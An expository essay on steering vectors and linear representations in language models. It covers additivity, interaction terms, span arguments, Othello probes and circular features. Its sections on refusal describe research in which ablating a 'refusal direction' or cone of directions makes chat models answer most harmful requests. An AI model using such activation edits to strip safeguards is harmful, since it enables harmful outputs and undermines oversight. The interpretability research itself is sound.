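The span argument's conclusion holds exactly in log-odds. Doubling (2, 0) doubles the change from 2 to 4, and adding both vectors produces both changes in full. In probabilities, adding (2, 0) once produces an increase of 0.46, but adding it again produces a further increase of only 0.22. "One unit" in steps 1 and 2 therefore has to mean a unit of log-odds.

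The two concepts don't disturb each other because the vocabulary contains every combination of them. Writing h = (s, t), the softmax formula gives "reine" a weight of e^(s + t), which is e^s · e^t. The other three weights factor in the same way, so the common factors cancel and leave

P(female) = e^s / (1 + e^s)

which doesn't depend on t. This is a case of Park and colleagues' theorem on intervention, in which steering one concept leaves causally separable concepts alone.

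Now delete "reine" and keep everything else. No word is both female and French any more, so the two concepts can't vary independently. Adding (2, 0) to h gives "queen" a probability of 0.67. Adding (0, 2) as well reduces it to 0.42, although the log-odds of "queen" against "king" stay at 1. The French vector has raised the weight of "roi", and "roi" takes probability from the other two words in proportion:

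| Vector added | king | queen | roi |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| (2, 0) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| (0, 2) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| (2, 2) | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Someone who added both vectors to get a French word for a woman would get an English word for a woman or a French word for a man, with equal probability. Larger strengths don't help: at (4, 4), "queen" and "roi" each have a probability of 0.49, and "king" has almost none. The vectors, their sum and the closure of the plane are the same as before, and only the vocabulary has changed.

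Real languages have gaps like this one. Finnish has a single pronoun, "hän", for both "he" and "she", so a vector for Finnish and a vector for female can't together produce a Finnish pronoun that refers only to women. In a longer text, a model could still convey the person's sex in other words, but single-word examples leave out this possibility.

### The interaction term

To measure how far two vectors a and b are from adding, choose a number f that describes the behaviour, such as a probability or a log-odds, and run the model four times: with both vectors, with each alone, and with neither. The interaction term is

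I = f(h + a + b) − f(h + a) − f(h + b) + f(h)

Subtracting the two separate effects, f(h + a) − f(h) and f(h + b) − f(h), from the joint effect, f(h + a + b) − f(h), always gives zero when f is affine. For the probability of "queen" in the three-word vocabulary, with a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 2), the result is 0.42 − 0.67 − 0.09 + 0.21, or about −0.12 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities.

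The size of I depends on how sharply f bends. If f is smooth, a Taylor expansion around h approximates it by a slope and a curvature:

f(h + u) ≈ f(h) + g · u + ½ uᵀHu

Here g is the gradient, the list of first derivatives of f at h. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope of f along coordinate i changes as coordinate j grows. The expression uᵀHu means u · (Hu).

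Substituting u = a + b, u = a and u = b into the interaction term makes most of it cancel. The copies of f(h) cancel because two have a plus sign and two a minus sign. The slopes cancel because g · (a + b) = g · a + g · b. What remains is

½ [(a + b)ᵀH(a + b) − aᵀHa − bᵀHb] = ½ (aᵀHb + bᵀHa) = aᵀHb

The last step uses the symmetry of H. So I ≈ aᵀHb, with an error that involves third and higher derivatives.

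With strengths α and β, the approximation becomes αβ · aᵀHb. Doubling both strengths doubles the part of the effect that comes from the slope but quadruples the interaction. Additivity is therefore a good approximation for small enough vectors, provided the slopes aren't zero, and it gets worse as the strengths grow. The three-word vocabulary shows the pattern. The figures are changes in the probability of "queen", in percentage points:

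| Strength of both vectors | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Interaction | Estimate from aᵀHb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 33.1 | 21.0 | −12.1 | −10.4 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 27.6 | −25.4 | −41.4 |

The interaction is about 4% of the sum of the separate effects at a strength of 0.1, 37% at a strength of 1, and 48% at a strength of 2. By then the estimate from aᵀHb is also poor, because it relies on the curvature at the starting point and the probabilities have moved far from their starting values.

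These two vectors are perpendicular, since (2, 0) · (0, 2) = 0, but they still interact. Additivity requires aᵀHb = 0 rather than a · b = 0. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) found that more nearly orthogonal steering vectors combined more successfully, but they observed this in particular vectors and models, and the algebra does not guarantee it.

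The interaction also depends on the choice of f. For the log-odds of "queen" against "king", H is zero and so is the interaction. The interaction is also zero for the log-odds of "queen" against all other words combined. On that scale, the French vector lowers the log-odds by exactly 1, with or without the female vector. The failure to produce a French word for a woman then counts as a side effect of the French vector rather than an interaction, though the model produces the same words whichever f we choose.

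### Why single-vector tests miss interactions

Multiplication is the simplest source of an interaction. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) works through a small system that multiplies two copies of its input x. If x = 3, the output is 9. Raising either copy by 1 gives 4 · 3 = 12, an increase of 3. Raising both by 1 gives 4 · 4 = 16, an increase of 7, which is 1 more than the sum of the separate increases. Raising either copy by 2 adds 6, but raising both by 2 adds 16 rather than 12, so the interaction grows from 1 to 4.

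Attention multiplies activations this way to compute its scores. The paper's remedy is to make one change first, then measure the slope for the other from the new position. With one copy already at 4, raising the other by 1 adds 4, which gives the correct total of 3 + 4 = 7. The equivalent for steering is to measure the effect of v_B with v_A already applied.

If both copies start at 0, raising either one alone has no effect, while raising both by 1 raises the output by 1. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) proves the general result that if two directions have no first-order effect separately, no number of first-order measurements can distinguish a model in which they interact from one in which they don't. Steps 1 and 2 of the span argument test each vector alone, so finding out whether the vectors interact requires testing them together, no matter how many prompts those steps cover.

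*Structure is not mechanism* (2026) found such a case in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. The researchers disabled rows of weights in the feed-forward layers, rather than adding vectors, and recorded the increase in loss, a measure of prediction error. Two rows in the same layer had small separate effects, 0.0218 and 0.0064, but their joint effect was strongly non-additive. The researchers call the interaction term "pairwise epistasis", a name from genetics. When they fitted a model of the loss with a term for each of 45 pairs of rows, this pair again had the largest interaction, although the fitting procedure wasn't biased towards it. The example shows that rows with weak separate effects can have a strong joint effect in a trained transformer, but not how often this happens with steering vectors.

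Interactions can also appear suddenly. The function max(0, x) has no curvature on either side of zero, so H is zero and the Taylor estimate predicts that effects add exactly. At x = 5, subtracting 3 lowers the output by 3. Subtracting 3 twice takes x to −1 and the output to 0, a drop of 5 rather than 6. The effects on such a unit add exactly until the combined change takes x past zero, and testing each change alone would not reveal where that happens.

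### How small is small enough?

For a vector added in an earlier layer, f includes all the layers that follow. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the resulting logits as

steered logits ≈ original logits + αJv

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. The right-hand side is affine in v, so to this approximation the span argument's conclusion about adding and scaling holds for the logits. The error grows with α² when α is small. Venkatesh and Kurapath call it "empirically negligible", but their experiments do not measure it. They compare steering by v with steering by v plus a random perpendicular vector, at strengths up to 3, and find similar scores from classifiers of traits such as politeness. Two curves can stay close together without either being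 straight.

*Transformer Field Theory* (2026) tests the approximation more directly. It increases the size of an added vector and compares the response with a straight line, then adds two vectors together and compares the joint response with the sum of their separate responses. Both comparisons showed a good match within a limited range of sizes, but non-linear and interaction effects grew beyond it. The paper notes that the test of pairs is slightly harder than the test of single vectors, because the sum of two equally long, nearly perpendicular vectors is about 1.41 times as long as either.

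This range need not be the same for every direction. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, estimate what they call the steering Hessian. Their f is a loss, minus the logarithm of the probability of a word that signals the desired behaviour, averaged over prompts. They prove that the matrix has two parts:

- The first comes from the softmax, and the Jacobian carries it back to the layer where steering takes place.
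- The second comes from the curvature of the layers in between.

At the last layer, leaving normalisation aside, only the softmax part remains.

Azizi and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four behaviours at three layers each. In all 36 cases, the largest curvature they estimated in any direction was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. A strength that is small enough for one vector may therefore be far too large for another of the same length. The curvature estimates are averages over 12 prompts, and the curvature for a single prompt may differ.

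Researchers sometimes assume additivity without the condition that the vector is small. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes C for the operation of normalising an activation and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, and reasons that

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so C(d) should show which words a steering vector d will promote. Taken literally, this can't be right for the models in question. RMSNorm gives the same result for d and 2d, so C(2d) = C(d), and the formula implies that doubling the strength changes nothing. It also leaves out the layers between the steering vector and the output.

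C(d) still helps predict the effects of steering. In three models, the value it assigned to the target word had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the change in that word's probability under steering. A rank correlation depends only on order, so it can be high even if effects neither add nor scale. Billa's result supports using C(d) to choose which concepts and layers to steer, but not to calculate how strong the effect will be.

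### When "lies in the span" says nothing

Some arguments rely on the span itself, for example by noting that a steering vector lies in the span of certain meaningful directions. How informative this is depends on the number of directions, because any d linearly independent vectors span a d-dimensional space. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, every vector, meaningful or not, lies in the span of 4,096 random vectors. The directions of a sparse autoencoder normally span the whole space too.

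With fewer directions, a vector usually lies only partly in the span. The natural measure is the share of its squared length that lies inside. The baseline is k/d, the average share for a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. Suppose a vector has length 1, and we measure it along d perpendicular axes that point in random directions, k of which span the subspace. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1. Because the axes are random, each square has the same average, 1/d, so the k squares for the subspace average k/d in total.

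*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version and also derives the spread around the average. For a subspace of 400 dimensions out of 4,096, the baseline is that a random vector has on average 9.8% of its squared length in the subspace, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The vector's cosine similarity with the nearest direction in the subspace is the square root of that share, about 0.31, which could easily be mistaken for a meaningful alignment.

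The same overlap between spans can be strong evidence in one model and weak evidence in another, because the overlap expected by chance differs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares groups of directions from sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds, scoring the overlap of their spans from 0 to 1. In GPT-2 the score was 0.683, but random subspaces of the same dimensions would score 0.592 on average. In Pythia-6.9B the score was only 0.274, but this is stronger evidence because it is more than nine times the random baseline of 0.029.

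Because activations are far from random, an overlap many times the random baseline can rule out chance without showing that the overlap is specific to one concept. That requires a comparison with other concepts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave a model the same responses after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other describing the same speaker as cautious. Nadaf used the differences in activations to extract a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four unrelated domains. These subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, which is 657 times the baseline of 4/5,120. But subspaces for writing style, extracted in the same way, overlapped with one another even more, at 0.801.

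*Line of Sight* (2025) tests whether a few sparse-autoencoder directions can be combined to closely approximate a given concept vector in a model that handles both images and text. This is more demanding than testing whether the vector lies in the span, because thousands of directions can usually be combined to match any vector exactly. Success with only a few is informative because most vectors can't be closely approximated that way.

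All these measures describe geometry, and a component's share of a vector's squared length need not match its share of the vector's effect. The vector (3, 1) has 90% of its squared length along the first axis. If the response is f(x, y) = x + 10y, adding the vector raises f by 13, and 10 of that comes from the second component, which has only 10% of the squared length.

If a vector lies in the span of other vectors and the response is affine over the range in question, the effects of those vectors determine its effect. For example, v_A raised A by 1 and B by 0.5, while v_B raised B by 1 and lowered A by 0.2, so 2v_A − v_B would raise A by 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 and change B by 1 − 1 = 0. This prediction uses only the existing measurements, but a new one is needed to confirm that the response is still affine at that point.

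## Is one direction enough for one concept?

A steering vector points in one direction, so it can capture a concept completely only if the concept occupies a line. A concept might instead occupy a subspace of several dimensions, a cone, or a polytope, which is a flat-sided shape with corners, such as a triangle. These shapes differ in what one can do to a member without leaving the shape. In this table, the cone consists of all sums of some independent vectors with non-negative weights, and the triangle lies in a plane that misses the origin:

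| Shape | Doubling a member | Reversing its sign | Adding two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin | stays inside | stays inside | stays inside |
| Subspace of several dimensions | stays inside | stays inside | stays inside |
| Cone | stays inside | leaves | stays inside |
| Triangle | leaves | leaves | leaves |

### Word analogies

The oldest evidence that a line can represent a concept comes from word vectors. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program computes woman − man + king and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. This works if the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". GloVe scores under 30% on BATS, the larger of the two analogy tests that Lee and colleagues compare, which suggests that many relations have no such common step.

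An analogy test, however, depends on the length of the step as well as its direction. If "queen" minus "king" is (2, 0) and "woman" minus "man" is (4, 0), both steps point the same way, but the prediction for "queen" misses by (2, 0). Both pairs fit the definition that Park and colleagues use, because it allows a cone. Nearly all their concepts, which they built on BATS, passed in Llama 2. Their model was newer than GloVe, but their test was also easier. A pair only had to line up with its concept better than random pairs did, whereas the GloVe test required finding the right word in a whole vocabulary.

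### Black and white, or mine and yours

The board game Othello provides a cleaner test because the true state of the board is always known. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves, with no description of the board. Non-linear probes recovered the positions of the pieces from its activations, but linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network, which has 8 layers and activations of 512 entries. It changed the probe labels from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty, as seen by the player about to move.

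| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest layer tested | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62% | 75% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63% | 99% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 91% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most likely colour for a square at that stage of the game is right 62% of the time, so the linear probe for colours began barely above that baseline.

Arithmetic shows how the labels can make such a difference. If x is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and y is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then a piece is black when x and y match and white when they differ. Any linear score ax + by sums to zero over the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and also over the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The black cases therefore can't both score higher than both white ones, so no linear probe can separate the colours. A non-linear probe can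 separate them by multiplying x and y.

The network also uses these directions. In 1,000 test positions, Nanda and colleagues added a probe direction to the activations at every layer to flip a piece from one owner to the other, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. An earlier, more complicated method, which edits the activations by gradient descent through a non-linear probe, averaged 0.12 errors. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a piece reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

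Even here, "one direction for one concept" is slightly inaccurate. Each square has three possible states, and the probe computes a score for each state and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Only the differences between the scores affect the probabilities, so each square needs two dimensions.

### Frequent facts and rare ones

Some facts have linear structure in a model and others don't, and the training text seems to affect which. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation they looked for a single affine map

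o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") at a middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). They estimated the matrix W by averaging the model's Jacobian over eight examples. They then used the map to edit the subject's activation, so that the model would name another object from the same relation, such as "guitar", and recorded how often this worked.

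The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text. It was above 90% once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In saved checkpoints of the OLMo models, relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good linear maps at that point. A model can also answer correctly without a good linear map for the relation. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when the prompt contained five examples, but edits based on the linear map worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. The researchers did not alter the training data to test the effect of frequency, so the link is still only a correlation.

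These maps are also weaker evidence for a common direction than they may seem, because a common direction requires every subject to move the same way, while a matrix can move each subject differently. For example, the matrix that swaps two entries takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 0), so one linear map produces two opposite steps, (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The results of Merullo and colleagues show that some relations are close to affine, but not that adding one fixed vector would take every country's vector to that of its largest city.

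### Why training might produce lines

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why differences between words point in the same direction. They simplify language by treating every possible next word as a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female. A text settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal, but not whether it is female.

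At the last layer, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" after a text d are f(d) · Δ₁, where f(d) is the final activation and Δ₁ is the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king". Let Δ₂ be "woman" minus "man". Suppose sex is independent of the other concepts, and the model has learned the correct log-odds. Every text that leaves sex open must then give both pairs the same log-odds:

f(d) · Δ₁ = f(d) · Δ₂, so f(d) · (Δ₁ − Δ₂) = 0

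The two differences can therefore disagree only in directions perpendicular to all of these activations. Within the span of the activations, they are identical.

Independence is a strong assumption, so Jiang and colleagues also look at gradient descent. If a text settles that the next word is female, the probability of "king" should be close to 0. A softmax reaches 0 only if the gap between two logits grows without limit, so training keeps pushing the words apart. Suppose the final activation is (1, 0) after a text that requires a female word and (−1, 0) after one that requires a male word. For a pair of words with difference Δ = (x, y), the relevant part of the loss is

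exp(−Δ · (1, 0)) + exp(Δ · (−1, 0)) = 2exp(−x)

Each step of gradient descent increases x and does not change y. If one pair's difference starts at (0, 1) and another's at (0, −1), the differences point in opposite directions. When they reach (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98. Jiang and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 in a more general version of this problem, in which the activations stay fixed while the word vectors are trained.

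In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between word differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. Llama 2 matched the theory less closely. The differences between paired French and Spanish sentences aligned better with related word concepts than with unrelated ones, but the similarities were much lower than in the simulations. The researchers suggest that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension. Their theory covers only the last layer and gives no particular reason to expect a complex behaviour to lie along a single direction in the middle layers.

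### Adding a vector and removing a line

Refusal of harmful requests, which chat models learn during training, is the most thoroughly studied behaviour of this kind. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference r between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the candidate that worked best on separate examples.

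They then changed the activations in two ways. Adding r at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Directional ablation, which removes the component along r from every activation at every layer, made them answer most harmful ones. If r̂ is r divided by its own length, the two operations are

addition: h → h + r

ablation: h → h − (r̂ · h) r̂

For r = (2, 0), they have these effects on two activations:

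| Activation | Adding r | Subtracting r | Ablating r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |

Adding r moves every activation by the same amount, and using 2r or −r instead changes the outcome. Ablating r removes each activation's component along the line that r spans, so the amount removed varies between activations. Using 2r or −r here makes no difference, because both span the same line as r. Yao and colleagues therefore object that Arditi and colleagues treat one list of numbers as two different objects, a displacement in one experiment and a line in the other. Both experiments are valid, but the claim that there is one refusal direction is stronger than either experiment supports.

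Successful addition shows that a displacement is enough to produce a behaviour, while successful ablation shows that the behaviour requires something along that line. Either can succeed without the other. If a model refuses when either entry of its activation is above 1, adding (2, 0) to (0, 0) causes a refusal, but ablating the first entry doesn't prevent refusals caused by the second. If a model refuses only when both entries are above 1, ablating the first entry prevents every refusal, but adding (2, 0) to (0, 0) doesn't cause one.

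Subtracting r reduced refusals about as well as ablating it did, but in all 13 models it caused a larger rise in loss on the model's own answers to harmless instructions. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction. Arditi and colleagues suggest that subtraction moves activations for harmful instructions towards those for harmless ones, but pushes activations for harmless instructions far outside their normal range, much as (−1, 1) moves to (−3, 1) in the table.

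Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof and say the direction might represent something other than refusal, such as harm or danger. *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. A model could still represent a request as harmful while an intervention suppressed its refusal. Finding one direction that works also leaves open whether others would work as well.

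### Cones of refusal directions

Other directions also control refusal, according to *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025). They used gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to search for vectors with two properties. Adding more of the vector must make refusal more likely, and ablating it must stop refusals while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. The first property is weaker than linearity because each increase in strength can raise the probability of refusal by any amount.

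In seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating a single vector found this way was about as effective as ablating the difference of means. On a set of 100 harmful requests, success scores rose from below 10% without intervention to between 53% and 80% with either method. The new vectors had fewer side effects, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell about 40% less on average than with the difference of means.

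The researchers then searched for whole cones of such vectors. They looked for perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

had both properties. To test a cone, they drew 256 vectors from it and ablated each in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models, though more of the sampled vectors worked poorly as the dimension rose. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest vectors became much less effective at five dimensions. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more entries (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, against 1,536 in the smallest).

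An example with two vectors shows why the weights can't be negative. Suppose a model refuses when x + y is above 3, where (x, y) is its activation. Adding b₁ = (1, 0) or b₂ = (0, 1) raises this sum, and so does adding any nonzero combination of them with non-negative weights. But adding b₁ − b₂ = (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged, and adding b₁ − 2b₂ = (1, −2) lowers it by 1. Both of these combinations lie in the span of b₁ and b₂, so we can't assume that every vector in the span promotes refusal just because b₁ and b₂ do.

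The example also shows that a single mechanism can produce a whole cone of vectors that promote refusal when added. This model uses only one number, x + y, which measures the activation along the direction (1, 1), so adding any vector with a positive dot product with (1, 1) promotes refusal.

Ablation is more demanding because ablating a partly aligned vector removes only part of the signal. If the activation is (2, 2), ablating (1, 1) reduces the sum of the coordinates from 4 to 0, while ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 2) and reduces the sum only to 2. If five perpendicular vectors were equally aligned with the direction the model uses, and the activation lay along that direction, ablating one of the five would remove only a fifth of the signal. A single direction would therefore explain some of the decline that Wollschläger and colleagues saw in larger cones, but it explains less well why so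 many ablations succeeded. In Gemma 2 2B, trying a few different vectors from a four-dimensional cone on each request also worked better than trying one vector the same number of times with random variation in the output, although this advantage disappeared with more attempts.

### Orthogonal and independent directions

The vectors that define a cone are perpendicular, but this does not make them independent inside a network. If r and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1, ablating v leaves the component of the current activation along r unchanged:

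r · (h − (v · h)v) = r · h − (v · h)(r · v) = r · h

Later layers, however, compute their updates from the altered activation. Suppose the next layer adds the first entry to the second, so that (x, y) becomes (x, x + y). The activation (2, 1) becomes (2, 3). If we ablate the first entry before this layer, the activation is (0, 1) and the layer leaves it unchanged, so the second entry ends up at 1 instead of 3. Ablating the first entry therefore changes the second, even though the two axes are perpendicular.

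Wollschläger and colleagues found this in practice. They looked for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means and then ablated each of the two in turn. Either ablation reduced the activations' alignment with the other direction in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

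cos(h, λ) = cos(h without μ, λ) and cos(h, μ) = cos(h without λ, μ)

Here "h without μ" is the activation at that layer when the model runs with μ ablated throughout. Ablation also shortens the activation, which can change its cosine similarity with a direction even when its component along that direction stays the same. For example, removing the first entry of (3, 4) raises its cosine similarity with (0, 1) from 0.8 to 1, although the second entry is still 4. One component usually accounts for little of the length of an activation with thousands of entries, so this effect should be small in a real model.

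The researchers penalised departures from this condition during the search and found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of one another and of the difference of means. Ablating any one of them worked better than ablating a random vector, although the later ones had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew with each additional direction ablated, and ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference of means. Ablating several differences of means from different layers did not produce this improvement. These results are better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are, because if the model relied on a single direction, ablating independent directions together would add little.

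The researchers used the difference of means to generate the target responses for every direction in their search, which may have made the directions more alike than necessary. Their definition of independence concerns ablation, so it does not establish that the effects of adding two independent vectors would sum.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline incomplete requests and requests for things they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a difference of means for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

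Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. On a test set where Gemma originally refused half of the requests it should refuse and half of the harmless ones, each direction raised both shares to at least 92%. Most directions did the same in Llama and Qwen, but the one for incomplete requests was weaker in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen. Differences between directions are hard to detect when the model refuses nearly everything, but the trade-off between warranted and unwarranted refusals was also the same at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals did vary. Some directions produced moral objections, while others produced confusion or reminders that the model is not human.

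Ablation separated the directions more clearly. The table gives the share of previously refused requests that each model no longer refused:

| Model | Ablating the direction for one kind of refusal | Ablating a direction estimated from all 11 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14–39% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 1–74% | 87% |

A small example reproduces this pattern. Suppose every kind of refusal combines a shared component c = (1, 0, 0) with a component of its own, giving directions such as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). These two have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding either one raises the shared component by 1, which would explain why they steer alike. But ablating (1, 1, 0) from the activation (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which keeps half of the shared component. The average of 11 such directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with c, because averaging shrinks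 the individual components, so ablating it removes almost all of the shared component.

Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues similarly found that many kinds of refusal share a small core of dictionary directions, while a larger set is specific to one or a few kinds. On this account, one direction can control whether a model refuses, but describing how it refuses takes more dimensions.

### Concepts with several values

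Refusal can be treated as yes or no, but other concepts, such as the kind of animal a word refers to, have several values and no natural opposites. Park and colleagues address these in their 2025 paper on categorical and hierarchical concepts, which again concerns the last layer. For a feature such as "is a bird", they look for a direction along which all bird words have the same component and all other words have a component of zero. They set the length of the feature's vector equal to that component, whereas their earlier theory defined a concept's vector only up to a positive multiple.

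Suppose all mammal words have the vector (2, 0, 0), all bird words (0, 2, 0), all fish words (0, 0, 2), and all other words (0, 0, 0). The first three vectors also represent the concepts "mammal", "bird" and "fish". The vector for "is an animal" is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), because all animal words have the same component along it and all other words have a component of zero.

Park and colleagues represent the concept "kind of animal" by the polytope whose corners are the vectors for its values. The polytope contains every weighted average of those vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In this example, it is the triangle of all vectors with non-negative entries that sum to 2. The average of mammal and bird, (1, 1, 0), is in the triangle. Doubling the mammal vector gives (4, 0, 0), and adding mammal and bird gives (2, 2, 0), both outside it. The three vectors span the whole three-dimensional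 space, so almost all of their span lies outside the triangle.

The researchers estimated such vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found the predicted geometry in both Gemma and Llama 3. However, Golechha and colleagues argue that arbitrary categories produce similar polytopes.

Someone can add any vector to an activation, even though the triangle limits which vectors represent a kind of animal. Adding the bird vector to the final activation with strength α raises the log-odds of any bird word over any mammal word by 4α, however large α is. But turning one value into another requires a vector of a specific length. Bird minus mammal is (−2, 2, 0). Adding it once to the mammal vector gives the bird vector, while adding it twice gives (−2, 4, 0), which is outside the triangle and represents no kind of animal. No multiple of it turns mammal into fish,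 which requires (−2, 0, 2). Three values therefore need two independent steering vectors, as with the three states of an Othello square, and a concept whose k values are the corners of a simplex (a triangle when k = 3) needs k − 1.

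## What happens when a concept lies on a curve?

The days of the week have a natural order that wraps around from Sunday to Monday. A circle suits them better than a line because each day can sit between its two neighbours. The circle spans a plane, so all the days lie in a linear subspace, but almost no point in that plane represents a day.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

Place the days at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). The day that comes k days after Monday is then at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)):

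| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−0.90, −0.43) | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.62, −0.78) |

The average of Monday and Wednesday is (0.39, 0.49). It points towards Tuesday, but its length is only 0.62, so it falls inside the circle. The average of Monday and Thursday has a length of 0.22 and isn't close to any day. Doubling Monday gives (2, 0), which lies outside the circle.

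A fixed steering vector can't represent "one day later" on this circle. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday, so it moves Friday roughly a day back instead of a day forward. Averaging the steps from each day to the next doesn't help, because the seven steps add up to zero and their average is the zero vector.

"One day later" is still a linear map here. Multiplying by the rotation matrix

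[0.62 −0.78; 0.78 0.62]

takes every day to the next one.

### Features that cannot be split

A plane might hold two unrelated one-dimensional features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a way to tell these cases apart. They define a feature as a function that gives each input in some set a point in a space of one or more dimensions. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

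- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b).
- **Mixture:** the points fall into two sets that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them.

A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is irreducible. The researchers' example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of a place, and their example of a mixture is the breed of a dog, with one axis for each breed. The coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent. If a weekday's first coordinate is 1, its second must be 0, and if the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78. Rotating the circle doesn't remove this dependence.

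Real activations rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores to measure how reducible a representation is. One is the least information that the two coordinates share across all rotations. The other is the largest fraction of points that fits inside a thin band around a straight line. Both scores describe how the points are distributed, but they do not establish that the model uses this structure.

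### Finding the circles and testing their use

To find irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in sparse autoencoders' dictionaries by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They looked for groups because a sparse autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many directions spread around its plane. Covering the circle with only a few directions would require combining them, which training discourages.

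The researchers found circles in GPT-2 for days, months and the years of the 20th century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, among 1,000 groups on a combination of the two scores. In Mistral 7B, the researchers found circles for days and months. The radius of the GPT-2 circles varied with a third, "intensity" dimension, so they suggest that the full shape is closer to a cone.

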